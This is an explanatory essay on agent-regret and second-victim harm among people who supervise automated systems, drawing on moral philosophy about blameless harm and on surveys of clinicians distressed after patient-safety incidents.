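# Agent-Regret and Second-Victim Harm Among Operators in Automation Accidents

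## What are agent-regret and second-victim harm, and why does automation raise them?

Agent-regret is the regret a person feels at having caused a harm, as distinct from regret that the harm happened. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term in "Moral Luck", an essay he first wrote for a 1976 symposium (reproduced online by The Information Philosopher). His example is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the driver as sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child suddenly darts out in front of him. Williams expects this driver to feel something that a bystander would not. He thinks friends will rightly try to talk the driver out of this feeling, but would have some doubts about him if he were persuaded too easily.

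Something similar can happen to a person who was not driving. Suppose a woman supervises a driverless shuttle bus from a control room. She is rested and well trained, she has checked the route, and she presses the button that sends the shuttle out. A few minutes later a man steps into the road from behind a parked van, and the shuttle's software does not detect him in time. She sees him on her screen and presses the stop button about as fast as anyone could, but the shuttle has already hit him, and he dies. She did her job competently, but she may still lie awake thinking she killed him.

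Philosophers ask whether such a feeling is reasonable. Clinical researchers separately study health workers involved in injuries to patients, and call these workers second victims. The supervisor's case falls between these two fields. She is an operator, a person who runs, drives or supervises an automated system while it works. More specifically, she is an overseer, an operator whose main task is to watch, approve or correct what the system does.

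### What the regret is about

Agent-regret differs from similar feelings in what the person regrets. The philosopher Jake Wojtowicz writes in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* that the lorry driver regrets both that the child died and that he killed him. A witness can regret the death, and even what the driver did, but only the driver can think "I killed him". People can also feel agent-regret over minor accidents, such as tripping and smashing a friend's vase.

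The two regrets usually occur together, but Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that a person can regret his own part in an event without regretting the event itself. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die, and so does not regret the death, but regrets that he fired a fatal shot. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank and keep the marksmen from knowing which. Wojtowicz observes that this custom would be pointless unless the marksmen might be troubled by their own part in the killing.

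Williams briefly allows one exception for spectators. A passenger sitting next to the driver may come to feel as the driver does, to the extent that he thinks he might have prevented the accident. Williams calls this "an agent's thought". A passenger may have it only occasionally, but the shuttle supervisor can hardly avoid it, because she is at her screen so that she might prevent accidents.

Guilt also concerns one's own act, but it is the painful sense of having done wrong, so a driver who kills someone should feel guilty if he had been drinking but not if he was driving carefully. Wojtowicz points out that the two feelings also depend on the outcome in different ways. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone already has something to feel guilty about, but a careful driver who does the same has nothing to regret, because he hasn't killed anyone.

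Several philosophers hold that agent-regret involves thinking that one was, or might have been, at fault. Wojtowicz rejects this, and in his usage a blameless driver who wrongly believes he was careless feels misplaced guilt. His usage seems more helpful because it separates a mistaken belief about fault from an accurate belief about what one did. But in the weeks after a death, people probably cannot always tell whether they feel guilt or agent-regret.

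Shame is directed at the self. The ashamed driver treats the accident as evidence of what sort of person he is, or of how he looks to other people. A blameless driver may well feel ashamed, but the accident doesn't support the poor opinion of his character that shame involves.

### Second victims

A second victim is a worker harmed psychologically by involvement in an event that injured someone else, the first victim. Albert Wu coined the term in 2000 for doctors harmed by medical errors. *An Evidence and Consensus-Based Definition of Second Victim* (Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues, 2022) widened it to any health care worker who suffers as a result of direct or indirect involvement in an unanticipated adverse event, an unintentional error or an injury to a patient.

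Second-victim harm is defined by the damage a person suffers and agent-regret by what the person thinks, so someone can have either without the other. A nurse who cannot sleep for fear of a lawsuit is a second victim but may feel no agent-regret. A driver who regrets his part in a death for thirty years but otherwise lives well has agent-regret and perhaps no injury that a clinician would record.

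The two concepts also treat fault differently. Vanhaecht and colleagues exclude only reckless or malicious workers from their definition of a second victim, so a doctor who made an honest but avoidable mistake counts. Some patient advocates and physicians therefore dislike the term, which seems to them to excuse professionals from answering for unsafe practice. The definition also covers only health care. Calling a pilot or a shuttle supervisor a second victim extends it by analogy, and the evidence about clinicians may not fully apply to them.

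### Four ways of being responsible

People in the supervisor's position often say that they feel responsible, and others often reply that they are not. Both can be right, because "responsible" can refer to several relations. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) borrow four categories from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, the tasks and duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. They then distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility, being called on to give one's reasons and being open to blame. For an operator who is not at fault, the four relations that matter most are causal responsibility, answerability, liability to compensate and blameworthiness.

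According to Porter and colleagues, a person is causally responsible for an event if they were one of its causes, even if they were not the main one. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the shuttle case, the set includes the man's step into the road, the parked van, the missed detection, the shuttle's speed and the supervisor's press of the departure button. The other conditions would not have produced a death without the button press, so the supervisor is a cause, and so is whoever parked the van. If a colleague had sent the shuttle out and she had only watched it, whether she was a cause would be harder to settle, since philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can cause anything.

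Answerability means owing other people an explanation or justification for a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. The dead man's family and the accident investigators can reasonably ask the supervisor what she saw, when she pressed stop and why she sent the shuttle out. She can answer them all, and her answers may clear her of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* records at least three senses of "answerability", some of them tied closely to a person's own judgements. Porter and colleagues think the moral demand for reasons applies only if the person had some control and could have foreseen the result. Strict moral answerability requires less, since a person can owe an account regardless of fault.

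Liability to compensate determines who pays for the harm. Porter and colleagues explain that to win a negligence claim under the common law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The supervisor breached no duty, so a claim against her should fail. The family may still recover money from the manufacturer under strict product liability if the detection system counts as defective, even if nobody at the manufacturer was careless.

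Compensation and agent-regret can also occur separately. Williams proposes asking whether news that an insurer had paid the victim would settle the person's unease. If it would, the person regards the harm as an outsider would, as a loss that someone had to cover. The news might easily settle the matter for the shuttle company's accounts department, but it probably would not settle the supervisor's unease. When someone has died, insurance money also cannot replace what the family lost.

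A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to blame them, which includes resenting them, demanding an apology and punishing them. Porter and colleagues hold that people deserve these responses only if they have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The supervisor did not fall short, so she is not blameworthy, though she is a cause of the death and has questions to answer about it.

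### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually require before they blame someone. The control condition is that the person had enough freedom or control in acting. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of what they were doing, its moral significance and its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that the person must have believed there was an alternative.

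In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. But most philosophers would not excuse him if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance if he had ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button. Likewise, a supervisor who skipped her training or never read the reports of earlier missed detections cannot simply plead ignorance.

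Supervising automation makes both conditions harder to meet. Operators often lack control because they have too little time to act. A driver who switches on a self-driving mode may have to agree to take over the moment the system requires it, but Porter and colleagues note that he often has too few seconds to do so effectively. The shuttle supervisor could decide whether the shuttle left the depot, but once the man stepped out, she could not have saved him, even by pressing the stop button.

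An overseer's knowledge falls short for a different reason. Engineers train a machine-learning system on data instead of writing a complete set of instructions for it, and Porter and colleagues say that this makes its outputs harder to predict than those of ordinary software. An overseer may know that the system occasionally misses pedestrians but be unable to tell when it is about to miss one. She may also know little about the decisions made by the many designers, testers, managers and others who shaped the system.

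How far ignorance excuses an overseer depends partly on how specific the knowledge required for blame must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement on this. Some philosophers think a person must have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to believe that someone might get hurt, which nearly every overseer believes. Even under the looser standard, the shuttle supervisor would not be blameworthy, just as lorry drivers do no wrong by driving carefully, though they know someone might get hurt. But her defence would have to rest on more than ignorance. It would also rest on the facts that she ran a reasonably safe service with proper care and could not have stopped this collision.

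If the overseer is not to blame, the machine or its makers might be. Porter and colleagues rule out the machine because an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The makers may have tested it conscientiously and still had no way to predict the failure. When an automated system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap. How often true gaps occur is open to argument, because in many accidents a manager is to blame for deploying the system too early or giving one supervisor too many vehicles. The overseer's position is much the same either way, because her agent-regret is about her own part in the death, which remains even if a manager is to blame.

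### Who the operators are

Automation creates more jobs in which a person has little control over a harm but is close enough to be one of its causes, or to have been expected to stop it. Airline pilots monitor an autopilot for much of a flight. Air traffic controllers use automatic conflict alerts to help keep aircraft apart. Train drivers, who often cannot stop within the distance they can see, work with systems that can regulate speed or apply the brakes. Safety drivers sit in self-driving cars under test, ready to take the wheel, and remote assistants help driverless cars when the software cannot resolve a situation. Clinicians act on AI readings of scans and recommendations about treatment. Office staff have begun to approve the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks using tools such as email or payment systems.

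These people lack control to different degrees. A pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to diagnose a fault, while a safety driver may have a second or two. Someone who approves an agent's payments has time to think and can refuse, but may see only a short summary of what the agent is about to do. A clinician can overrule a recommendation, though Porter and colleagues warn that a workplace culture of deference to AI can make this harder.

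The difficult question about agent-regret concerns people who are not at fault, and the examples of the lorry driver and the shuttle supervisor assume that they are faultless. Fault is rarely so clear in real cases. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and its safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues think the driver had certainly been negligent, but they object that she alone was held criminally liable when investigators had documented serious engineering failures and Uber faced no charge.

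Wojtowicz builds much of his argument on a real driver known as Patricia, who killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. She said that both of them were in a sense to blame, and the man's family took her to court. Wojtowicz asks readers to set these complications aside and treat her as faultless. That is reasonable in a philosophical argument, but an accident investigator or an employer cannot do the same. Wojtowicz also allows that a negligent person might feel guilty about the negligence and feel agent-regret about a result nobody expected, so an overseer who glanced away for a moment could feel both about the same death.

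## Is it reasonable to feel responsible for a harm one was not at fault for?

Most people would understand why the shuttle supervisor lies awake, even if she was not negligent. It is harder to say whether her feeling is reasonable. Philosophers usually ask whether such a feeling is fitting, meaning that things are as the feeling presents them. Fear of a rockfall is fitting because rockfalls are dangerous, but fear of a harmless house spider is not, however natural it may be. Guilt presents a person as having done wrong, so it does not fit the supervisor. If agent-regret fits her, it must be about something other than fault, and she must be right about that thing.

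### Williams's argument

Ordinary regret, as Williams describes it, rests on the thought that it would have been much better if things had gone otherwise. Anyone who hears of the child's death can think that, but the driver can also think that he might have acted otherwise. He had no reason to change his plans that morning, but the child would be alive if he had left a minute later or taken another road, and he deeply wishes he had.

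Williams thinks people can feel agent-regret about almost anything they cause by doing something intentionally. The driver intended to drive, and his driving caused the child's death, though he never intended to kill anyone. The supervisor likewise intended to send the shuttle out.

Much of the argument then depends on the driver's friends, who try to get him to see the death as a spectator would, but would have doubts about him if he did so too readily. Their doubts suggest that they see something special in his relation to the death, which remains even though he was not at fault. If his feeling were simply a mistake, like a false belief that he had been speeding, they would want him to drop it at once and would hardly think less of him for doing so.

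The driver may also want to do something for the family, even if it is only symbolic. Williams thinks that if the driver can do nothing for them, he may still want to make amends and may express that wish through some other act, perhaps one that has little to do with the victims.

Williams concludes that it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel responsible for a harm one was not at fault for, and that a theory of rationality that ruled the feeling out would be insane too. He argues that nobody can cleanly separate what a person wills from what merely results. The driver can disown everything he did not intend only by treating responsibility as a fairly superficial idea, with a limited use in smoothing things over. Taking seriously what he has done in the world means accepting that some unintended results are his simply because they happened.

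Williams grants that agent-regret can become irrational and self-punishing, and he leaves open how much of it is appropriate after any particular accident. He claims more generally that human life without such feelings would differ from ours far more than philosophers tend to suppose. That seems true, but it does not quite show that the feelings are fitting, since envy is also deeply rooted in human life and much of it may be mistaken. Later experiments suggest that the friends' unease might also have another explanation.

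### Nagel's doubts about agency

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the 1976 symposium, in a paper also called "Moral Luck". He begins with a principle that most people rely on when they excuse someone, that nobody deserves moral judgement for what was outside their control. Nagel applies it consistently to everything that depends on luck, which includes part of an act's results, the situations a person faces, the temperament they bring to them, and the earlier causes of both. Once these are excluded, hardly anything is left that the person did, and actions start to look like mere events. Nagel does not think anyone can live with this view of themselves, and he leaves the conflict unresolved.

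The faultless lorry driver will feel terrible about his part in the child's death but has no reason to reproach himself, so Nagel does not count the case as one of moral luck. It would become one if the driver had been slightly negligent, say by failing to have his brakes checked. He would then blame himself for the death, although the same neglect would have given him little to reproach himself with if no child had run out.

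Williams agrees with Nagel that people cannot accept a role for luck in morality and leave their moral ideas unchanged, though he describes himself as the more sceptical of the two about those ideas. Neither would blame the supervisor, but Nagel's argument complicates the reassurance her colleagues will probably offer first, that the death was out of her control. The parked van and the missed detection were out of her control, but so were the rota that put her on shift and the upbringing that made her conscientious. If lacking control over such things meant she had no connection to the death, she would also have no connection to any safe journey she has supervised. She can agree that she lacked the control that blame requires and still regard sending the shuttle out as something she did.

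### What exactly the driver regrets

On what Wojtowicz calls the standard picture, agent-regret begins with regret about the result. The driver regrets that the child died, sees that his driving caused the death, and so regrets his driving too. This describes most real cases well, but Wojtowicz denies that agent-regret has to work this way.

Besides the rifleman in the firing squad, Wojtowicz offers a counterexample that is nearly the same as the lorry driver case except for the victim. A driver detests a certain warmonger and has often wished him dead. Wojtowicz makes the driver Bob Dylan, whose song "Masters of War" expresses much the same wish. One day, while driving carefully, the driver accidentally runs the man over. He would have been delighted if another lorry had hit the warmonger, so he doesn't regret the death itself, and any regret about his act can't come from regret about the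 death. Wojtowicz thinks the driver might still be racked with regret at having killed someone.

The driver would have felt no regret as a bystander, so the standard picture can't explain his regret by holding that every death is regrettable, even this one. A defender of that picture could also say that there is a bad result after all, because the driver has become a killer. Wojtowicz accepts this, since it explains the regret by what the man did and what that has made of him, as Wojtowicz himself proposed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, about a Dutch woman who belonged to a plot to assassinate Hitler. To avoid endangering the plot, she turned out three Jews she had been sheltering. They were then killed, and she hated Hitler most of all for having made her a murderess.

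The warmonger example seems to show that the standard picture fails as a definition. It is weaker evidence that results are unimportant, because being a killer would hardly be bad if deaths were not usually bad. Operators also rarely hate the people their machines injure. In practice, the example suggests only that telling the supervisor the man was terminally ill, or would have walked under the next bus, may make his death seem less of a loss without changing her thought that she killed him.

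Some philosophers suspect that a driver who dwells on his own part is thinking about himself when he should be thinking about the child. Wojtowicz replies that the driver can think about both. He would be self-absorbed only if he cared too little about the child, and the fault would then lie in what he cares about.

People can also know what they did and feel no agent-regret about it. Wojtowicz, in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, imagines that Maddie smashes her friend Zack's vase through no fault of her own. She says it is a shame about the vase, perhaps offers to replace it, and is perfectly content when an insurer pays. She knows she broke it, but it doesn't matter to her that she was the one who did. Wojtowicz also describes Arnold, a grandfather who killed a tree as a boy by carving into it. Arnold now thinks of this the way he thinks of his grandson's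 carvings, as a silly thing a child did. Wojtowicz expects people to mind Maddie's attitude more than Arnold's, and he suggests that the difference between regret and agent-regret lies in what people identify with or care about. It seems to follow that people can care too little about what they did, as well as too much.

*Reasons for Regret* claims to correct Williams on the thought at the core of agent-regret, which it takes to be "how much better if I had done otherwise", with the stress on "I". Williams says something very close to this, so the correction seems slight. The paper also makes a more interesting claim, that someone who feels agent-regret accepts the act as their own and takes a kind of responsibility for it, even if it was an accident. Susan Wolf has defended a similar idea, that a decent person takes responsibility for more than they are to blame for.

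### Misplaced guilt

A sceptic can accept all these descriptions and still think that the driver feels guilty by mistake. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog points out that people often feel guilty about things they are not morally responsible for, so guilt is a poor sign of wrongdoing. The post recommends regret instead, because regret focuses on the victims and on repairing the damage. On this view, the driver's friends should keep telling him that it was not his fault until he believes them, and his trouble should then pass.

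The sceptic is probably right about much of what people feel after accidents. Hirschfeld-Kroen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that people morally judged accidental harm more harshly when they had caused it than when they had only observed it. If two people did the same thing with the same care, they are equally blameless, so at least some of the extra harshness must be an error.

But the driver may already believe his friends. Wojtowicz thinks he can readily affirm that he was driving safely and still feel differently from a bystander. If the feeling depended on a false belief about fault, it should weaken once he gave up that belief. This reply isn't decisive, because feelings often outlast the beliefs that would justify them. Nervous passengers stay afraid of flying after learning how safe it is, and their fear is still unfitting.

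The nervous passenger's fear presents a safe flight as dangerous, whereas the driver's regret correctly presents him as having killed a child. Friends could correct every false belief he holds and he would still believe he killed a child, because he did. His regret therefore has a basis in fact that misplaced guilt lacks.

*Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* disputes the usual account of guilt, which ties it to wrongdoing. It argues that a person can feel guilty merely for having caused something bad, without believing they did wrong. On this account, guilt involves a sense that part of oneself has been implicated in the bad event. This broader use of "guilt" would cover much of what others call agent-regret, so the dispute is partly about words. The important question is whether the supervisor thinks she did wrong or only that she caused the harm, whichever word she uses.

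### Apologising without having done wrong

Sussman raises a harder objection about what the driver wants to do. It is easy to understand why Williams's driver wishes he had not killed someone, but he also wants to make amends in person, and perhaps to ask for forgiveness. These desires belong to remorse, the feeling of someone who has done wrong and accepts that they owe something for it. Marcia Baron, in *Remorse and Agent-Regret* (1988), writes that the driver's feeling cannot be separated from his having been the agent, and the same is true of a remorseful person's feeling. Agent-regret may then look like remorse without its justification. Sussman finds it paradoxical that the driver should blame himself when others who know the same facts should not blame him.

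One could drop the self-blame and say that the driver merely wishes he had not been the one who caused the harm. Sussman thinks this loses what was distinctive about agent-regret, since the driver's wife could equally wish that he had not been driving, and she has nothing to apologise for. One could also say that the driver owes amends because he gets the benefits of a risky activity, so it is fair that he bear the costs when it goes badly. Sussman objects that the driver's insurance could then pay the whole bill, and no personal gesture would be necessary.

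Sussman's own solution starts before the collision. As the lorry bears down on the child, the driver is an innocent threat: he is doing nothing wrong, but she would have the right to defend herself, even by force that might injure or kill him. A motorist at the junction might be entitled to ram the lorry to stop it. Sussman adds that the driver might in turn be entitled to defend himself, so they have become enemies through bad luck, though none of them has wronged another. After the accident, the driver and the family need some way to acknowledge together that this hostility is over. There is no ritual for this, so they borrow the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, expecting to hear that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman, like the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie, thinks the driver should also put up with the family's anger for a time.

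Sussman compares the driver's apology to his own offers to pay for dinner with his father. He always offers, and his father, who is much richer, always insists on paying. The offer is sincere because Sussman would pay if his father let him, even though both know his father won't. The driver's apology can be sincere in the same way. It doesn't have to include a promise to drive differently, because he was already driving well. Sussman thinks the driver may gradually absolve himself if the family never does, and his agent-regret can then turn into ordinary personal regret.

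Sussman's account explains the apology well, but it may not explain as well why someone feels regret when there is nobody to be reconciled with. Suppose the lorry had killed a hermit with no family or friends. The driver would have no one to ask for forgiveness, but he would surely still think about what he had done, and it would be odd to call this pointless from the first day.

A simpler reply is that "I killed him, I wish I hadn't, and I would like to do something for his family" contains no contradiction and doesn't imply a fault. People offer to replace things they broke by accident without thinking they were careless. Williams also observes that someone who makes a purely self-interested choice can decide well, be unlucky, and wish he had acted otherwise while still standing by the decision. The supervisor could say the same about pressing the departure button. The objection does succeed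 against a driver who thinks he deserves blame or punishment, because that thought is false. Sussman would say this concedes too much, since he thinks agent-regret includes something like self-blame. If it does, that part is hard to defend, but the rest of agent-regret doesn't depend on it.

### Doubts about one's own care

Some philosophers, including Brian Rosebury in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* (1995), tie agent-regret to possible fault. Williams's driver can always wonder whether he could have been a little more careful, and his agent-regret may be this doubt, persisting after everyone else has cleared him.

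Sussman sets out the reasoning behind such a doubt, although he does not think it is a complete explanation. Most people know that they tend to judge themselves leniently, and the driver has a great deal at stake. A decent person in his place would therefore not trust his first impression that he had done nothing wrong. Wrongly clearing himself would also be worse than wrongly blaming himself. If he owes the family an apology and never makes it, he does them an injustice, whereas an unnecessary apology is usually a kindness. So he has reason to act as though he were at fault until somebody less biased has looked into it.

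This explanation accounts very well for the friends' behaviour. A driver who is at peace within the hour can't have considered the matter properly, which would make anyone uneasy. A few months later, when an inquiry has cleared him, his friends can encourage him to believe its finding. Williams's evidence seems to fit this explanation at least as well as it fits his own.

Overseers have more room for such doubts than the lorry driver has. Witnesses or skid marks may show how he drove, but much of an overseer's task is paying attention, which leaves few traces. A system log may record when the supervisor pressed the stop button, but not whether she was looking at the right part of the screen two seconds earlier. Working out whether a faster reaction would have helped means reconstructing something that never happened, including the connection delay and the shuttle's braking on that stretch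 of road. Even if reacting half a second sooner would have saved the man, someone still has to decide whether a competent person could have reacted that fast. Sussman notes that many activities have no clear standard of due care. Remote supervision is a new job, and its standards are probably less settled than those for driving a lorry.

Still, doubt and agent-regret can occur separately. Suppose investigators prove to the supervisor's satisfaction that no reaction of hers could have saved the man. She no longer has reason to doubt her reaction, but she still sent out the shuttle that killed him. Rosebury's explanation implies that she would then feel only a bystander's regret, which seems unlikely. Wojtowicz's rifleman raises the same difficulty, since he knows exactly what he did and isn't worried that he aimed carelessly. Conversely, the passenger in the cab may be full of doubt though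 he killed nobody.

The reply depends on a guess about how a fully cleared operator would feel, and many operators can't be fully cleared. They may never know how much of their distress is doubt about whether they were at fault and how much is regret at what they did. The distinction is still useful to the people around them. A good investigation can relieve the doubt, but an operator who accepts its findings may understand them and still be upset.

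### Why people admire guilt about accidents

Psychologists have tested reactions much like those Williams attributes to the driver's friends. The Very Bad Wizards podcast episode *You Shouldn't Feel Bad (Except You Should)* (2021) describes how people tell someone who has caused an accident not to feel too guilty, because it was out of their control, but also don't want that person to excuse themselves immediately.

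Anderson, Kamtekar and colleagues (2021) report six studies in *"False Positive" Emotions, Responsibility, and Moral Character*. They call an emotion a "false positive" when a situation triggers it although it is not appropriate there, such as guilt at having accidentally spilled coffee on someone. In the first two studies, observers rated a person who felt guilty about an accident as morally better, less likely to commit moral offences and less to blame for the accident than a person who felt no guilt.

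The remaining studies tested rival explanations and looked for consequences. In the third, gratitude also improved people's opinion of someone's character, but fear did not. How emotional the person seemed overall did not explain the results. In the fourth, extreme guilt no longer improved that opinion, for instance when a person felt guilty about an accident they had not caused. The fifth used a trust game, in which a player typically decides how much money to give someone who may return a share. Observers were more willing to trust a person who had felt guilty about an accident. In the sixth, participants predicted how guilty they would feel about accidents, and those who expected more guilt tended to score lower on a psychopathy scale.

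Wahlers, Hart and Lambert (2024), in *Judging the guilt of the un-guilty*, suspected that when someone says they feel awful about an accident, observers respond to their apparent concern for the person they hurt rather than to their apparent self-blame. In an experiment with 299 participants, people who expressed guilt again received better ratings for character and likability. Statistical analysis suggested this was because they seemed concerned and understanding. If anything, apparent self-blame lowered some of the ratings. A second experiment, with 503 participants and more realistic methods, had similar results. The third, with 653, varied concern and self-blame separately, so that a person could express either, both or neither. Concern improved judgements of character and likability at least seven times as much as self-blame did.

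These results offer another explanation of the unease Williams noticed. A driver who recovers too quickly may seem not to care about the child, and his friends may wonder what else he wouldn't care about. They can have this doubt without thinking that guilt would have been correct. In the studies by Anderson and colleagues, observers blamed the person who felt guilty less than the one who felt no guilt, so they liked him better while disagreeing with his judgment of himself.

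In ordinary life too, people can admire an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Parents may trust a new babysitter more when she gets up every five minutes to check that the baby is breathing. Her anxiety is evidence that she is conscientious, not that the baby is in danger, and if the baby is perfectly well, it doesn't fit the situation. Guilt about an accident can likewise be good evidence of character even when the person who feels it was not at fault. Sussman similarly argues that even if agent-regret were irrational, a person who was immune to it would more probably be shallow or arrogant than unusually clear-headed.

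Williams's observation that people would think less of a driver who felt nothing therefore gives little support to agent-regret. The experiments don't count against it either. The researchers asked about guilt, which they assumed to be inappropriate after an accident, and studied what observers infer from it. Their central example, a coffee spill, is also much less serious than a death. The better argument for the supervisor's regret is that she sent out the shuttle that killed a man, which is a serious thing to have done even by accident. This argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing how she felt, and it gives her no reason to think she deserves punishment.

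## What happens to clinicians after a patient is harmed, and how much of it is agent-regret?

Much of the evidence about how people feel after harming someone at work comes from hospitals. Many clinicians suffer for weeks or months afterward, and a minority for years. Most surveys count them all as second victims, whatever is troubling them, so it is hard to tell how many feel agent-regret.

### From Wu's editorial to the consensus definition

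When Albert Wu was a junior hospital doctor, another resident missed the signs of pericardial tamponade, a build-up of fluid that squeezes the heart, on a patient's electrocardiogram. The patient had to go to the operating room late that night. News of the mistake spread quickly, and *Medical error* (Wu, 2000) compares the other doctors to a jury that found the resident incompetent. Wu was dismayed by their lack of sympathy and secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake.

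Wu thought that precise-looking tests and impressive machines had led people to expect perfection from doctors. Hospitals therefore treated each error as an anomaly and looked for someone to blame, although in Wu's view many errors came from ordinary routines and devices. The resident missed something doctors are supposed to notice, so some guilt may well have been appropriate. Wu objected to how colleagues treat a doctor who has made a mistake, and that objection holds whether or not the doctor is right to feel guilty.

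The best-known account of second victims' experiences comes from the University of Missouri's health system, where staff investigating incidents noticed how much their colleagues were suffering. In a 2007 survey, 175 of 1,160 employees, about one in seven, said a safety event in the past year had caused them personal problems such as anxiety, depression or doubts about their ability to do the job. About two-thirds of the 175 had received no support from the institution.

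Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues then approached 43 people for *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider "second victim"* (2009). They had found nearly all of them through the hospital's investigations of incidents between 2003 and 2007. They interviewed 31 for about an hour each: ten physicians, eleven nurses and ten others, such as managers and therapists. The events had happened three weeks to 44 months before the interviews, and 14 months before on average.

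Scott and colleagues describe recovery in six stages:

1. **Chaos and accident response.** The clinician works out what has happened, often while still treating the patient, and may be too shocked to think clearly.
2. **Intrusive reflections.** The clinician replays the event and keeps asking what they missed.
3. **Restoring personal integrity.** The clinician looks for someone trustworthy to talk to and wonders whether colleagues will ever trust them again. Gossip makes this much harder.
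4. **Enduring the inquisition.** The institution investigates, and the clinician worries about their job, their licence and a possible lawsuit.
5. **Obtaining emotional first aid.** The clinician looks for help, often without knowing whom they can safely or legally talk to.
6. **Moving on.** The clinician drops out, survives or thrives.

The first three stages can overlap. Dropping out could mean leaving the profession or only moving to another unit. One person who had "survived" could admit to a mistake that hurt a patient but had not worked out how to forgive themselves. Another, who worked on an ambulance, took a test ride before the end of the same shift to find out why the blood pressure readout had been so troublesome, because they wanted some good to come of what had happened.

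The stages describe these 31 people vividly but are less convincing as a general timetable. Scott and colleagues found their interviewees through investigation files, so naturally one of the stages is enduring an investigation. They also asked whether each event was an error or an unexpected outcome, but their symptom counts combine the two. Of the 31 people, 24 reported frustration, 21 anger, 20 flashbacks, 20 a loss of confidence and 19 remorse. Sussman reserves the word "remorse" for people who have done wrong, and the counts don't show how many of the 19 had.

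The quotations are more informative. One interviewee still cried about a child the same age as their oldest daughter, and remembered feeling horribly sad that they couldn't do more for the child. This sounds like grief, or distress at being helpless, rather than regret at having hurt someone. Another would forget the event for a while and then go over it again, asking what they could have said or done differently. That sounds more like doubt about whether one was careful enough, which Rosebury thinks explains the lorry driver's feeling.

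Wu used "second victim" to mean a doctor who had made an error. In 2009, Scott and colleagues defined second victims as health care providers who were involved in an unanticipated adverse event, either an error or an injury to a patient, and were traumatised by it. A provider who had made no error could therefore qualify. Vanhaecht and colleagues made this explicit in 2022, after reviewing 83 publications and holding a series of expert meetings. They wanted the definition to include near misses and events in which the patient did badly even though the clinician did nothing wrong.

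They also replaced "traumatized" with "negatively impacted", because trauma is a medical diagnosis and nobody should need a diagnosis to count as a second victim. And they removed a sentence saying that second victims frequently feel personally responsible for what happened to the patient, because they thought it was a clarification that didn't belong in a definition. A hospital deciding whom to help has good reason to prefer the wider definition. But it covers both a cleaner who was shaken by a death on the ward and the nurse who gave the fatal injection, and only the nurse is likely to think that she killed someone.

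### How many clinicians suffer, and how badly

*Second Victims* (2019), a primer on the US government patient-safety website PSNet, describes a much-cited survey of more than 3,000 physicians in the United States and Canada. It reports that 92% had been involved in an event, ranging from a near miss to a serious error, and that 81% had felt some job-related stress because of it. "Some stress" is a broad category, so the 81% probably includes doctors who had a bad week as well as doctors who never quite recovered.

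In *The second victim phenomenon in Japan*, Aikawa, Tomooka and colleagues (2026) asked health professionals about the most memorable safety incident they had been involved in or had observed. Of 884 respondents, 78% reported at least one reaction from a long list that included worry, fatigue and headaches. About 54% reported anxiety, 49% guilt and 40% regret. Nearly a quarter had symptoms for more than a year, including the 10% who still had them. Only 4% had left their work, and 57% said they had overcome the event and used the experience to improve.

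The same people also completed a version of the Second Victim Experience and Support Tool, the standard questionnaire in this field, and only 29% met its threshold for psychological distress. The 78% probably reflects how many health workers feel bad after an incident that stays with them, and the 29% how many are in a worse state. Quoting only the 78% makes the problem look more severe than it is, although 29% is still a lot of people.

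*H-SVEST* (Cohen, Sela and colleagues, 2024) describes the original questionnaire, which has 29 first-person statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into nine groups. Two cover psychological and physical distress, and four cover support from colleagues, supervisors, the institution and people outside work. The other three cover confidence in one's professional ability, thoughts of leaving the job, and absence from work.

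Researchers average a person's ratings within each group. Aikawa and colleagues, who used a revised version that also covers resilience, counted people as distressed if their average was at least 4. Someone who agreed with half of the statements about distress and was neutral about the rest would score 3.5 and not be counted as distressed.

A hospital can use the questionnaire to learn how badly its staff are doing and whether they feel supported. But none of the nine groups covers whether the respondent was at fault, whether they caused the harm, or what thought upsets them, so a careless surgeon and a faultless one could have identical scores.

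Scales designed to measure regret come a little closer. *Validation of the German version of two scales (RIS, RCS-HCP)* describes regret as the state of someone who believes things would have turned out better if they had acted differently. It cites a Swiss survey in which 15% of nurses and 10% of physicians felt such regret within a single month. This definition does not distinguish Williams's lorry driver from a doctor who ignored an obvious warning sign, because both hold that belief.

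Estimates vary widely between studies. Bryan, Ketley and colleagues (2026), in *Second victim syndrome in surgeons*, reviewed 36 papers, most of them one-off surveys, and pooled the numbers where they could. They estimate that after an adverse event 54% of surgeons feel guilt (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%), 56% feel anxiety and 51% have disturbed sleep. *Second victim syndrome in intensive care unit healthcare workers* gives a range of 12% to 68% for guilt. Estimates also depend on the period researchers ask about. Vanhaecht and colleagues cite studies in which between 9% and 39% of health workers were second victims within six months, and one in which the figure was 86% over a five-year period.

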